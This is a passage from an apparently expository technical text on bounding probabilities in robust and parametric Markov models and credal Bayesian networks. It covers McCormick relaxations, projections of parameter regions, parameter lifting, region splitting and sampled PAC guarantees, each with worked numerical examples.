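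Even the strengthened program is not always exact. Suppose that for both components, outcomes 1 and 2 have probabilities in [0, 0.5] and outcome 3 has a probability in [0, 1]. The following joint distribution satisfies every constraint, including the marginal equations. The score for each pair of outcomes is in brackets.

| First component | Second: outcome 1 | Second: outcome 2 | Second: outcome 3 |
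|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 1/8 (score 0) | 1/8 (score 1) | 0 (score −1) |
| Outcome 2 | 1/8 (score 1) | 0 (score −2) | 1/8 (score 0) |
| Outcome 3 | 0 (score −1) | 1/8 (score 0) | 3/8 (score 0) |

Its expected score is 0.25. Each component has four vertices, and checking the 16 vertex products shows that no pair of independent components has an expected score above 0. McCormick's inequalities are exact for a single product pᵢqⱼ, but the same pᵢ appears in several products, and the inequalities do not capture every relation between those products.

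### Adding the radii of norm balls

If the uncertainty sets are balls around estimated distributions, another ball can enclose their product. If P is within L1 distance ε₁ of an estimate P̂, and Q is within ε₂ of Q̂, then P ⊗ Q is within ε₁ + ε₂ of P̂ ⊗ Q̂. This follows from changing one component at a time, first from P̂ ⊗ Q̂ to P̂ ⊗ Q and then to P ⊗ Q. The first step changes the probability of each pair of outcomes x and y by P̂(x) times the change in the probability of y. Since the factors P̂(x) sum to 1, the absolute changes sum to the distance between Q̂ and Q, which is at most ε₂. The second step adds at most ε₁ for the same reason. Alexander Strehl proved this rule for L1 balls, and Schnitzer and colleagues extend it to all Lp norms, including balls with curved boundaries that have no finite list of vertices.

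The machine's ranges correspond to balls around (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8). The L1 radius sums the changes in both outcomes' probabilities, so the radii are 0.4 and 0.2. Under the product of the centres, the probability of exactly one failure is 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.44, and the combined ball has radius 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The probability of an event can change by at most half the L1 distance, so the range is 0.44 ± 0.30, or [0.14, 0.74]. This is wider than the interval range and does not prove the requirement.

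Part of the loss comes from adding the radii, and part from the shape of the ball. The product distribution farthest from the centre, at p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, is at a distance of 0.48. A ball of that radius would contain the product set but still give [0.20, 0.68].

The sum of the radii also grows with every component. Two distributions are at most 2 apart in L1 distance, so once the radii add up to 2, the ball contains every distribution. This happens with ten components of radius 0.2 each.

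### Three or more components

Relaxing a product of three probabilities, pqr, takes two stages. The first introduces a variable for pq and relaxes the product with the four inequalities. The second does the same for the product of that variable and r, using the variable's range, which is found by multiplying the bounds on p and q. Each further component adds another stage.

For n components with m₁, …, mₙ outcomes, write J = m₁ × … × mₙ for the number of joint outcomes. Schnitzer and colleagues introduce n − 1 variables for each joint outcome. Including the equations that make each component's probabilities sum to 1, the program has

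4(n − 1)J + 2(m₁ + … + mₙ) + n + 1

constraints, not counting marginal equations. Three components with four outcomes each need 540. The count is proportional to J for a fixed number of components, but J itself grows exponentially with n.

Relaxing in stages can lose precision even when every component has only two outcomes. If we add an untested third component to the machine, its failure probability r can be anywhere in [0, 1]. We want to bound the probability that an even number of components (none or two) fail. At r = 0, this requires the first two components both to fail or both to work, which has probability at most 1 − 0.26 = 0.74. At r = 1, it requires exactly one of them to fail, which has probability at most 0.58. The exact maximum is therefore 0.74, but the interval relaxation gives the useless bound of 1.

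The two-stage McCormick program gives 0.78 if one combines the first two components and then adds the third, even with the marginal equations. In its worst distribution, the third component fails with probability 1/3. Exactly one of the other two fails with probability 0.70 when the third fails and 0.18 when it works, so the total is ⅓ × 0.70 + ⅔ × (1 − 0.18) = 0.78. The values 0.70 and 0.18 are the two extremes of the interval relaxation for the first two components. Both are allowed because the pair's distribution in each case must satisfy only the multiplied intervals in the second stage, while the tighter inequalities from the first stage apply only to the average over the two cases. In the real machine, the first two components would behave the same whether or not the third fails.

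The order of multiplication also affects the bound. If the first or second component, rather than the third, is multiplied last, the bound is 0.75. A requirement of at most 0.76 can therefore be proved in two of the three orders.

The convex hull has an exact linear description, but its size is exponential in the number of variables, as Raghunathan, Cardonha and colleagues (2022) note in *Recursive McCormick Linearization of Multilinear Programs*. They study how to choose the order of multiplication, which many solvers base on an arbitrary ordering of the variables. Finding the order that needs the fewest extra variables is NP-hard.

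Reusing an intermediate product can make the bound tighter as well as the program smaller. Raghunathan and colleagues use the example x₁x₂x₃ − x₂x₃x₄ − x₁x₃x₄, with every variable in [0, 1]. Its true minimum is −1. If x₁x₂, x₂x₃ and x₁x₃ each get a variable that appears in only one term, the relaxed minimum is −4/3. If the first and last terms both use the same variable for x₁x₃, the minimum is −1, because the program can no longer make x₁x₃ small in one term and large in the other. (The paper attributes the bound of −1 to a grouping that reuses x₃x₄ instead, but that grouping still permits −4/3, at x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 2/3 and x₄ = 1.)

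Products of components can also share variables. Three components with four outcomes each have 64 joint outcomes, so using separate variables at both stages requires 128. The first two components have only 16 different products, so sharing those reduces the total to 80.

### Choosing a method

For the two-component machine, the methods give these ranges for the probability that exactly one component fails:

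| Method | Range | Proves at most 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex enumeration | [0.26, 0.58] | Yes |
| McCormick envelopes | [0.26, 0.58] | Yes |
| Multiplied intervals | [0.18, 0.70] | No |
| Added L1 radii | [0.14, 0.74] | No |
| Marginals only | [0, 0.90] | No |

For a larger model, the choice depends mostly on how many vertices the components have. The next table compares problem sizes when each of a component's k outcomes has the interval [0, 2/k]. The "sorted" column counts the problems that remain if one lists the vertices of all but one component and solves for the last one by sorting. The final column leaves out marginal equations.

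| Components and outcomes | Joint outcomes | Vertex products | Sorted | McCormick constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with 2 outcomes | 4 | 4 | 2 | 27 |
| 2 with 10 outcomes | 100 | 63,504 | 252 | 443 |
| 3 with 4 outcomes | 64 | 216 | 36 | 540 |
| 3 with 10 outcomes | 1,000 | 16,003,008 | 63,504 | 8,064 |
| 12 with 2 outcomes | 4,096 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 180,285 |

If only one component is uncertain, the product set is already convex and none of these methods is necessary. If there are at most a few hundred vertex products, enumeration is the natural choice because it is exact and needs no linear programming software. With two outcomes per component, enumeration often remains the better choice for larger numbers of components, because each added component doubles the number of vertex products, while the McCormick program grows slightly faster. Sorting also makes enumeration practical for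 two components with ten outcomes.

McCormick envelopes are most useful for a few components with many outcomes each, such as three components with ten outcomes each. They require solving a linear program for every state and action in every round, but in the benchmarks of Schnitzer and colleagues the resulting values matched those from enumeration. The linear program should include the sum and marginal equations, which add little to its size. If the bound narrowly misses the requirement with three or more components, another order of multiplication is worth trying.

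The interval relaxation needs only sorting, so it is a quick first attempt whenever the joint outcomes are few enough to list. If it proves the requirement, no tighter bound is needed. Adding radii makes sense mainly when the uncertainty is given as balls rather than intervals and the balls have too many vertices to list, or no vertices. If the counts behind an L1 ball are available, Clopper–Pearson intervals with McCormick envelopes are usually the better choice.

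Thirty components with two outcomes each have more than a billion joint outcomes, too many for a program to list for every state and action. The marginals-only relaxation can avoid this if the value function is a sum of terms that each depend on a few components. Liu and colleagues show that a program can then work with the joint distributions of those small groups, as long as the distributions of overlapping groups agree on the components they share. The bound on the inner problem remains sound, but it allows for every possible correlation between the components.

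## Relaxing parameters that are shared across a model

The relaxations for independent components bound the inner problem at one state and action. These bounds combine directly into a robust value if the uncertainty set is rectangular. In many learned models the set is not rectangular, because the same unknown quantity affects several states.

Parametric models represent shared parameters with expressions such as θ, 1 − θ or 0.25θ₁ + 0.75θ₂, which are always polynomials here. Each parameter has a known range, and the uncertainty set contains one ordinary model for every permitted choice of parameter values.

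Suppose a valve opens with probability θ each time a controller sends it a pulse, where θ is somewhere in [0.2, 0.6]. A procedure succeeds if the valve opens on the first pulse and stays shut on the second. In the corresponding Markov chain, the first state leads to a second with probability θ, and the second leads to success with probability 1 − θ. All other transitions lead to failure, so the procedure succeeds with probability θ(1 − θ).

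This probability is 0.16 at θ = 0.2, peaks at 0.25 when θ = 0.5, and falls to 0.24 at θ = 0.6, so its true range is [0.16, 0.25]. Checking only the endpoints of the range for θ would give an unsound maximum of 0.24. Checking the endpoints was enough for independent components because the objective was linear in each component's distribution, but θ(1 − θ) is quadratic in θ.

If θ may differ between the two states, checking the endpoints of its interval is again enough, because the result is linear in each copy of θ. The lowest probability is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and the highest is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The range [0.08, 0.48] is sound but far too wide. Its lower bound is too low to prove that the procedure succeeds with probability at least 0.15, although it does.

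The loss arises because the two states have different worst values of θ. If the valve had to open on both pulses, success would have probability θ², and a low θ would be bad at both states. The range would then be [0.04, 0.36] with or without separate copies of θ.

### Why the exact problem is hard

The Hamiltonian cycle construction showed that evaluating even one fixed policy is NP-hard in general for coupled uncertainty sets, which link the probabilities at different states. Finding the best policy is at least as hard. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) concludes from this hardness that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the worst case over sets with flat faces in time polynomial in both the size of the model and the number of correct digits.

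The number of parameters strongly affects how hard verification is. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) considers whether some parameter values raise a reachability probability to a given threshold. For Markov chains with a fixed number of parameters, deciding this takes polynomial time. With arbitrarily many parameters, it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is NP-hard and may be harder than any problem in NP.

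Policy evaluation is easier for some coupled sets. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an efficient method for those bounded by an Lp norm. Learned intervals on shared parameters usually produce sets of other shapes, so they are relaxed instead.

### From intervals to a region of parameter values

Schnitzer and colleagues begin with the intervals from parameter tying, one for each distinct probability expression. If the data give the interval [l, u] for an expression f, the parameters must satisfy l ≤ f(θ) ≤ u. Their uncertainty region contains the parameter values that satisfy all these constraints and lie within the known parameter ranges.

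The Mars rover shows what this step gains. Suppose its two satellite channels have unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. At position A, a command gets through with probability θ₁. At position B, the probability is θ₂, and at position C it is the average of the two. The rover has never visited position D, where the probability is 0.25θ₁ + 0.75θ₂. It has spent most of its time at C, so the data give a narrow interval there:

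| Position | Probability | Interval from data |
|---|---|---|
| A | θ₁ | [0.50, 0.90] |
| B | θ₂ | [0.50, 0.90] |
| C | 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ | [0.60, 0.65] |
| D | 0.25θ₁ + 0.75θ₂ | [0, 1] |

The interval at C means that θ₁ + θ₂ is between 1.2 and 1.3. Since θ₁ and θ₂ are each at least 0.5, neither can exceed 0.8. These constraints define a thin quadrilateral with corners (0.5, 0.7), (0.5, 0.8), (0.7, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5). Evaluating the expression for D at the corners gives a range of [0.55, 0.725], even though the rover has no data from D.

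If the intervals contain the true probabilities with confidence 1 − β, the region contains the true parameters with the same confidence. The region is convex when the expressions are linear. However, the parameter values must still be the same in every state, so the robust Bellman equation does not apply directly.

### Three rectangular relaxations

The local projection lets nature choose a different point of the region for each state and action. At each one, the possible distributions are those that some point of the region produces. For linear expressions, the inner problem is a linear program:

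minimise Σ P(s′; θ) V(s′) over all θ in the region

Here P(s′; θ) is the probability of moving to s′ when the parameters equal θ. Value iteration must solve a linear program for every state and action in every round, but none is needed beforehand. The constraints never change, so a solver can start from the corner that was optimal in the previous round. With few parameters, one can also list the corners once and evaluate the objective at each.

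The local projection still loses information. Suppose a command must get through at A and then at B, which happens with probability θ₁θ₂. Over the region, this probability ranges from 0.35 to 0.4225. Under the local projection, nature can use θ₁ = 0.5 at A and θ₂ = 0.5 at B, although no point of the region has both values. The range widens to 0.25 to 0.64.

Grand-Clément shows that this construction gives the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. A method that treats states and actions separately therefore cannot use a smaller set without excluding some of the original models. He also proves that, for a fixed policy whose choices depend only on the current state, the worst case over this set equals the worst case when an adversary can pick a new model from the original set at every step, after seeing the state and action. If the valve's θ could change between pulses, [0.08,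 0.48] would be the exact range rather than a conservative one.

The expression-wise projection replaces the region with one interval per distinct expression. For each expression, two linear programs find its minimum and maximum over the region, so N expressions require 2N linear programs. These programs are independent and can run in parallel. The projection produces an ordinary interval model, which value iteration can solve by sorting.

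Replacing the region with intervals discards relationships between the outcomes of a single action. Suppose that at another unvisited position, a command arrives with probability θ₁, and the wheels then grip with a known probability of 0.6 or slip with probability 0.4. The value of the next state is 1 if they grip, 0 if they slip, and 0.5 if no command arrives. The expected value is

0.6θ₁ + 0.5(1 − θ₁) = 0.5 + 0.1θ₁

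which is at least 0.55 under the local projection. The expression-wise intervals are [0.30, 0.48] for gripping, [0.20, 0.32] for slipping and [0.20, 0.50] for no command. They allow the distribution (0.30, 0.32, 0.38), whose expected value is 0.49, even though slipping can never be more likely than gripping.

The parameter-wise projection finds the minimum and maximum of each parameter, which takes 2K linear programs for K parameters. These bounds form a box around the region. To bound a linear expression over the box, one uses each parameter's upper or lower bound according to the sign of its coefficient. This requires no further linear programs, and the result is again an interval model.

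| Relaxation | Linear programs beforehand | Work per state and action in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Local | None | One linear program |
| Expression-wise | Two per distinct expression | Sorting |
| Parameter-wise | Two per parameter | Sorting |

The largest rover benchmark in the paper has about 1.7 million states, 1,543 distinct expressions and six parameters. For this benchmark, the parameter-wise projection needs 12 linear programs and the expression-wise projection about 3,000. The local projection needs more than a million in every round unless one lists the corners of the region.

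### The order of the relaxations

Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the relaxations are nested:

true set ⊆ local ⊆ expression-wise ⊆ intervals from data

expression-wise ⊆ parameter-wise

For the first inclusion, a single point θ of the region produces the distributions of any model in the true set at all states and actions. The local projection allows each of those distributions separately, so it allows the model.

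The second inclusion holds because every distribution that the local projection allows at a state and action comes from some point θ in the region. Each outcome then has probability f(θ), where f is that outcome's expression. f(θ) lies between the minimum and maximum of f over the region, which are the endpoints of the expression-wise interval.

The third inclusion holds because every point of the region satisfies the intervals from the data, so the minimum and maximum of an expression over the region lie within that expression's original interval. The last inclusion holds because the box contains the region, so the minimum over the box is no higher than the minimum over the region, and the maximum is no lower.

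All these sets contain the true set, so a policy computed from any of them inherits the PAC guarantee. The hierarchy does not rank the parameter-wise intervals against the intervals from data, and the rover example shows why:

| Position | From data | Expression-wise | Parameter-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [0.50, 0.90] | [0.50, 0.80] | [0.50, 0.80] |
| B | [0.50, 0.90] | [0.50, 0.80] | [0.50, 0.80] |
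| C | [0.60, 0.65] | [0.60, 0.65] | [0.50, 0.80] |
| D | [0, 1] | [0.55, 0.725] | [0.50, 0.80] |

The parameter-wise intervals are narrower than the original ones at A, B and D. At C, the parameter-wise interval is six times as wide as the original, because the box keeps the limits on θ₁ and θ₂ but not the limit on their sum. The box therefore allows both reliabilities to be 0.8, which the data at C rule out.

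Intersecting the parameter-wise intervals with the original ones fixes this with very little extra computation, and the result is still sound because both sets contain the true values. It can still be looser than the expression-wise projection, as at D. With a single parameter and linear expressions, the region is an interval, so the box is exact and the two projections agree. The expression-wise projection is the natural default, since it usually gave nearly the same bounds as the local projection in the paper's benchmarks. The parameter-wise projection is mainly useful when there are too many expressions to solve two linear programs for each.

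The method also works with L1 balls, which become linear constraints on the parameters if the expressions are linear. Ellipsoids lead to second-order cone programs, which are harder but still tractable convex problems. For such sets, the expression-wise projection may no longer fit inside the original set, because intervals do not limit the total change as an L1 ball does.

### Making polynomial constraints linear

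If a command must pass through both channels, the probability that it succeeds is θ₁θ₂, and the constraint from its interval is no longer linear. Schnitzer and colleagues introduce an auxiliary variable for each product and relax it with the McCormick inequalities. If a product has more than two factors, they do this in stages. Sums are already linear, so they need no auxiliary variables.

Every expression is then linear in the parameters and auxiliary variables, so all three projections work as before. The relaxation is sound because true parameter values satisfy all the inequalities when each auxiliary variable equals the product it represents. Every state and every round of value iteration uses the same enlarged region, so it is built only once.

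The factors can also be the same parameter. Suppose we merge the valve's two pulses into a single transition to success with probability θ(1 − θ) = θ − θ². Let z stand for θ², with θ in [0.2, 0.6]. Two of McCormick's inequalities now coincide, leaving three:

z ≥ 0.4θ − 0.04

z ≥ 1.2θ − 0.36

z ≤ 0.8θ − 0.12

The third inequality gives θ − z ≥ 0.2θ + 0.12, which is at least 0.16. The first two give θ − z ≤ 0.6θ + 0.04 and θ − z ≤ 0.36 − 0.2θ. These bounds meet at θ = 0.4, where both equal 0.28. The relaxed range is therefore [0.16, 0.28], which is much closer to the true range of [0.16, 0.25] than the [0.08, 0.48] that separate copies of θ give.

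The remaining error comes from treating the two factors as separate variables. At θ = 0.4, the inequalities allow z to be as low as 0.12, although θ² is 0.16.

Merging steps this way keeps both uses of θ in one expression. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a "big-step" transformation of parametric Markov chains to reduce the dependencies between transitions before the relaxation.

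The same inequalities also turn data about a product into bounds on the parameter. Suppose many runs of the whole valve procedure give an interval of [0.22, 0.26] for θ(1 − θ). Then 0.6θ + 0.04 must be at least 0.22, which rules out every θ below 0.30. The exact constraint rules out values below about 0.327, so the linear version recovers most of the information. Rebuilding the inequalities with the narrower range [0.30, 0.60] would tighten them further.

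### When no parameter value fits

The region can be empty even if each interval can be satisfied on its own. Suppose the rover's data gave [0.50, 0.60] at both A and B and [0.70, 0.75] at C. The average of two numbers no greater than 0.60 can't reach 0.70, so no pair of reliabilities would satisfy all three constraints.

If the parametric model is correct, its true parameters satisfy all the intervals with probability at least 1 − β, so the region is empty with probability at most β. Checking whether the region is empty is therefore a statistical test of the model's structure, with a false-alarm rate of at most β, or 0.1% at the confidence level that Schnitzer and colleagues use. The test does not identify the faulty assumption. The coefficients at C might be wrong, the channels might interfere with each other, or their reliability might have changed while the rover was collecting data.

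A non-empty region does not show that the assumed structure is right. With the original intervals, [0.50, 0.90] at A and B and [0.60, 0.65] at C, suppose that both channels have reliability 0.85 but interference at C reduces the probability there to 0.62. All three intervals contain the true probabilities, yet the region limits each reliability to 0.80 and so excludes the real system. The resulting guarantee is invalid, and the non-empty region gives no sign of the problem. With more data, the intervals at A and B would narrow around 0.85 and the region would become empty.

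The test is also weaker for polynomial models, because the enlarged region may contain points even when the true region has none. If the enlarged region is empty, the true region is still guaranteed to be empty.

When the region is empty, Schnitzer and colleagues fall back on the original intervals, which they note always contain the observed frequencies. This is guaranteed only if each transition has its own interval. Pooling assumes that certain transitions have equal probabilities, which is part of the structure that an empty region casts doubt on. It is therefore safer to recompute the intervals without pooling. They will be wider, but they do not depend on the parametric model.

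### Bayesian networks with uncertain tables

Repeated parameters also cause conservative bounds in Bayesian networks. Each row of a variable's probability table gives its distribution for particular values of its parents, the variables that point to it. If the rows are estimated from data, each has its own uncertainty set, called a credal set, and a network with such sets is called a credal network. The rows are usually assumed to vary independently, so the distribution chosen for one row does not restrict the choice for another.

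The maximum marginal probability is the highest probability that an event can have under any permitted choice of tables. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) computes an upper bound on it. The event may involve the output of a decision rule, which the paper adds to the network as another variable.

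One example concerns a disease with three strains, of which only the third is severe. At most 10% of patients have it. A patient with the severe strain tests positive with probability 0.5 and has symptoms with probability v, where v is in [0.4, 0.8]. Given the strain, the test result and the symptoms are independent. The rule is to treat patients who have both a positive test and symptoms, or neither. The goal is to bound the probability that a patient has the severe strain but receives no treatment.

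For a patient with the severe strain, the rule withholds treatment with probability

0.5(1 − v) + 0.5v = 0.5

The two uses of v cancel, so the true maximum is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

In a large network, the sum for an event's probability has too many products to list. Wijk and colleagues therefore compile the network into an arithmetic circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications that computes the same sum with fewer operations by sharing common factors. Setting inputs to 0 or 1 selects the combinations that belong to the event.

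Each addition in their circuit branches on the values of one variable, and the circuit branches on a variable's parents before the variable itself. The parents' values are therefore already fixed at each addition, so exactly one row of the variable's probability table applies. Wijk and colleagues move that row's probabilities onto the branches as weights, which turns the circuit into a sum-product network where every addition is a weighted average.

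The same row can apply at several additions. In the medical example, the circuit branches on the strain, then the test result, then the symptoms, so the symptom row for the severe strain appears twice, once after a positive test and once after a negative one. In the real network, both copies must have the same v. The relaxation drops this requirement and allows the weights to vary separately at each addition, just as the local projection allows the parameters to vary separately at each state.

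A single pass up the circuit then finds the maximum. At each addition, the program chooses the permitted weights that give the highest average of the values below, and at each multiplication it multiplies the values. If the circuit has size |S| and each choice of weights takes at most time L, the total time is O(|S|L). The result is an upper bound because the relaxed problem includes every case in which all copies of a row agree.

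After a positive test, a patient without symptoms goes untreated, so the program sets v = 0.4 and gets 0.6. After a negative test, a patient with symptoms goes untreated, so it sets v = 0.8 and gets 0.8. The average is 0.7, and multiplying by the prevalence gives a bound of 0.07. This bound is too loose to prove a requirement of at most 0.06, although the true maximum of 0.05 satisfies it.

Wijk and colleagues show that the bound equals the true maximum in a modified network where each variable's table may depend on all variables earlier in the branching order. In the medical example, the symptom probability can therefore depend on the test result, unlike in the original network. If the circuit instead branches on the symptoms before the test, the symptom row appears only once. The test's row appears twice, but its probability is known exactly, so both copies are the same. The bound becomes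 0.05, which is the true maximum.

This suggests branching on uncertain variables early, wherever the graph allows. Wijk and colleagues also try several orders and keep the lowest bound, which is sound because every order gives a valid upper bound.

The same calculation also gives a lower bound. For each row with several copies, using one copy's weights everywhere gives a real network from the uncertainty set, so its probability cannot exceed the true maximum. A local search then tries other copies. In the medical example, setting v to either 0.4 or 0.8 throughout gives 0.05, which matches the upper bound from the best order, so 0.05 is exact.

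The running time is linear in the size of the circuit, but the circuit can be exponentially larger than the network. Computing an event's probability is intractable in general, even when all tables are known. Uncertain tables add a separate difficulty. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (2026) notes that finding the bounds is NP-hard even for networks of constant treewidth, which are tree-like and allow efficient ordinary inference. Dropping the requirement of equal weights avoids the difficulty added by uncertain tables, but computing the probability remains intractable in general.

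Wijk and colleagues tested the method on 960 queries from a collection of 377 small and medium-sized networks. An exact solver could answer 768 of them in 16 gigabytes of memory. On those queries, the upper bound exceeded the true maximum by 0.0018 on average. Computing the bound took 2 milliseconds after 6 milliseconds of compilation, while the exact solver took 626 milliseconds. Searching 30 orders reduced the average error only to 0.0015.

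The order mattered more on the other 192 queries, where the bound from a single order was on average 0.022 above the best of the 30. No exact answers are available for these queries, so the true error of the bounds is unknown. On a network of 70 variables with a decision rule, compilation took 287 seconds and computing the bound took another 4. The upper and lower bounds differed by 0.092 on average, so the true maximum remains quite uncertain. The near-exact results therefore apply to the easier problems, and the method's guarantee is more useful on the harder ones, where the exact solver ran out of memory.

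Later work has mostly addressed other questions about these networks. *Branch and Bound Search for Exact MAP Inference in Credal Networks* (Marinescu, Cozman and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact method for finding the most probable assignment of values to variables, under either the most or the least favourable tables. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* calculates how much an event's probability varies when the parameters are uncertain. This variance measures the typical error rather than the worst case.

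*Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (Sangalli, Krak and De Campos, 2025) bounds marginal probabilities in chains of variables without using a circuit. A belief function can assign probability to a set of outcomes without dividing it among them. Suppose a variable A has four values, each with probability between 0.2 and 0.3, and an outcome b of the next variable has probability at least 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 given those values, respectively. The true minimum probability of b is 0.52, reached when the first two values of A each have probability 0.3 and the other two each have probability 0.2.

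Sangalli and colleagues show that a belief function that matches A's intervals can give 0.54, which is not a valid lower bound. This function assigns 0.2 to each value, 0.1 to the first two as a pair and 0.1 to the last two as a pair. The 0.1 assigned to the last pair cannot go to the first two values, so the function excludes the worst case, in which those two values receive all the remaining probability. For intervals that satisfy an extra condition, they construct a belief function that does guarantee sound bounds. These bounds can be loose because the method multiplies the conditional probabilities within a set instead of taking the smallest. For example, a pair with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9 contributes as if its probability were 0.72. Sangalli and colleagues compared their intervals with the exact bounds for chains, which are easy to compute, and found that their intervals were often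 too wide to be practical.

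## Tightening a bound that does not settle the question

A relaxed bound on the wrong side of the threshold may reflect a real violation or only a loose relaxation. Looking for a real violation first is easier, because fixing the parameters gives an ordinary Markov model that standard software solves quickly. A single violating parameter value shows that the property fails. If the search finds none, the next step is to refine the relaxation and recompute the bound.

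In the valve example, the procedure succeeds with probability θ(1 − θ) for some θ in [0.2, 0.6], and giving each of the two pulses its own copy of θ bounds this probability between 0.08 and 0.48. Suppose each success uses fuel, so the probability must be at most 0.24. The upper bound of 0.48 is too loose to show whether this requirement holds. The middle of the range, θ = 0.4, gives exactly 0.24, which is allowed. But the middle of the upper half, θ = 0.5, gives 0.25, so the requirement fails.

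When there are many parameters, a common way to search for a violation is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that worsens the result fastest. It can handle thousands of parameters, but it searches only locally, so failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists.

### Splitting the parameter range

If the limit is 0.35 instead, no value of θ violates it, and only a tighter bound can prove this. One way to get a tighter bound is to split the range of θ into pieces and bound each piece separately. The two copies of θ can still differ within a piece, but by no more than the width of that piece.

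| Equal pieces | Bounds for each piece | Combined bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.08, 0.48] | [0.08, 0.48] |
| 2 | [0.12, 0.32], [0.16, 0.36] | [0.12, 0.36] |
| 4 | [0.14, 0.24], [0.18, 0.28], [0.20, 0.30], [0.20, 0.30] | [0.14, 0.30] |

Every permitted θ lies in some piece, so the combined bounds are sound. With two pieces, the lower one already has a bound of 0.32, so only the upper one needs splitting again to prove the limit of 0.35. This takes three pieces instead of four. Similarly, proving that the probability is at least 0.15 takes eight equal pieces, but only four if one splits just the undecided ones.

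In *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016), Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues turned this idea into a practical method called parameter lifting. Earlier tools computed the reachability probability as a fraction of two polynomials in the parameters, which often became too large to analyse. Parameter lifting avoids this formula by giving every state its own copy of each parameter and letting an adversary set each copy to its lowest or highest value. This turns the parametric Markov chain into an ordinary MDP whose actions are the adversary's choices. Solving the MDP once for the highest probability and once for the lowest gives the two bounds.

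The adversary needs only the two extreme values. If every copy is fixed except the one at a state s, the probability of reaching the target from s is f/(1 − g), where f is the probability of reaching the target without returning to s, and g is the probability of returning to s first. Both f and g are linear in the remaining copy, so the ratio is monotonic over the range and its maximum is at one end. This argument fails if a transition probability contains a power such as θ².

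If the original model is already an MDP, the agent also has choices, and the result is a game between the agent and the adversary. Quatmann and colleagues describe their method as the first sound and feasible one for this case, because the implementation of the only earlier algorithm relied on an unsound shortcut.

In the experiments, the program kept splitting until it had classified at least 95% of the parameter space as satisfying or violating the requirement. It finished 21 of 24 benchmark runs within an hour, including a Markov chain with 45 million states. The older method in PRISM finished only two correctly, even with the best of 30 configurations for each run.

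### How the number of pieces grows

All three runs that parameter lifting failed to finish had four parameters. Splitting each parameter's range into four gives 16 boxes for two parameters, 256 for four and more than a million for ten. Splitting only the undecided boxes helps, but Quatmann and colleagues still found exponential growth. For a 379-state model of a semi-autonomous vehicle, they needed 162 boxes and less than a second with two parameters, but 621,175 boxes and about 15 minutes with four.

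These numbers partly reflect the task. Classifying 95% of the space requires many small boxes along the boundary between values that satisfy the requirement and values that violate it. If a requirement holds everywhere in a box, there is no such boundary inside it, so proving this can take far fewer small boxes.

A second experiment divided the parameter space into 625 equal boxes without further splitting. This allows 25 intervals per parameter when there are two parameters, but only five when there are four. For the vehicle model, which has four parameters, about 41% of the boxes remained undecided. Testing the corners of these boxes showed that most contained both parameter values that satisfied the property and values that violated it. Only 5.3% of all boxes could have been undecided because the relaxation was too loose, so a tighter relaxation would have helped little without smaller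 boxes.

Splitting may also never finish if the threshold equals the true worst case. The valve's probability is at most 0.25, but any piece [a, b] that contains 0.5 has the upper bound b(1 − a), which exceeds 0.25 however narrow the piece is. This method therefore cannot prove the limit of 0.25, even though it holds, but it can prove a limit of 0.26 with 20 equal pieces.

### Using intervals instead of adversarial choices

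Generalized parameter lifting, by Heck and colleagues, keeps the splitting loop but replaces the MDP with an interval Markov chain. The interval on each transition is the range of its probability over the current box. The method allows the extremes of that range to occur inside the box, so it can handle arbitrary polynomials, including powers of a parameter.

The interval chain also avoids listing combinations of extreme values. A state whose probabilities involve 22 parameters needs about four million actions in the MDP, but only one interval per transition in the interval chain. On a test model of this kind, the original method took 126 seconds with 22 parameters and ran out of memory with 23, while the new method took less than a second with up to 31.

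The intervals may include zero, so a transition can disappear for some parameter values. The process might then stay in a group of states forever, and the robust Bellman equation can have several solutions. Heck and colleagues merge each such group into one state with an added option of never leaving, which makes the solution unique. This allows a parameter to represent a yes-or-no design choice by taking the value 0 or 1. One benchmark combined 16 such choices, or 65,536 designs, with two continuous parameters. The method verified all the designs together in 0.62 seconds using 128 boxes, whereas checking them one at a time took 699 seconds.

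On benchmarks that both methods support, the new method took 1.46 times as long as the other on average. The large gains came from adding the big-step transformation, which replaces the paths through a loop-free, single-parameter part of the chain with direct transitions. Merging the valve's two pulses this way gives the exact range, [0.16, 0.25], without splitting.

If several of the new transitions share a factor, the algorithm routes them through an extra state so that the factor appears only once. This can expose more paths to merge. Heck and colleagues prove that the transformation never loosens the bounds. It keeps the parameters in their original order along each path, because swapping them can make the bounds worse.

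To test the method on hard thresholds, the researchers used gradient descent to search for the worst parameter values. They set the threshold slightly beyond the worst result they could find, by as little as 0.00001, and then tried to prove that it held. For one benchmark with 100 parameters, the proof took two seconds and needed only one box. Without the big-step transformation, the method ran out of time after an hour with only five parameters. The transformation never increased the number of boxes, but on some circuit models it took more time than it saved.

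### Statistical guarantees from sampled parameters

Splitting proves a bound for every parameter value. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for a simple formula. They draw parameter settings at random, solve the ordinary model for each, and fit a polynomial to the results with a linear program that minimises λ, the largest error on the samples. For an error rate ε and confidence 1 − η, the number of samples must be at least

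(2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + m)

where m is the number of coefficients in the polynomial plus one. With confidence 1 − η, the polynomial is then within λ of the true result for all but a fraction ε of the parameter settings, as measured by the sampling distribution.

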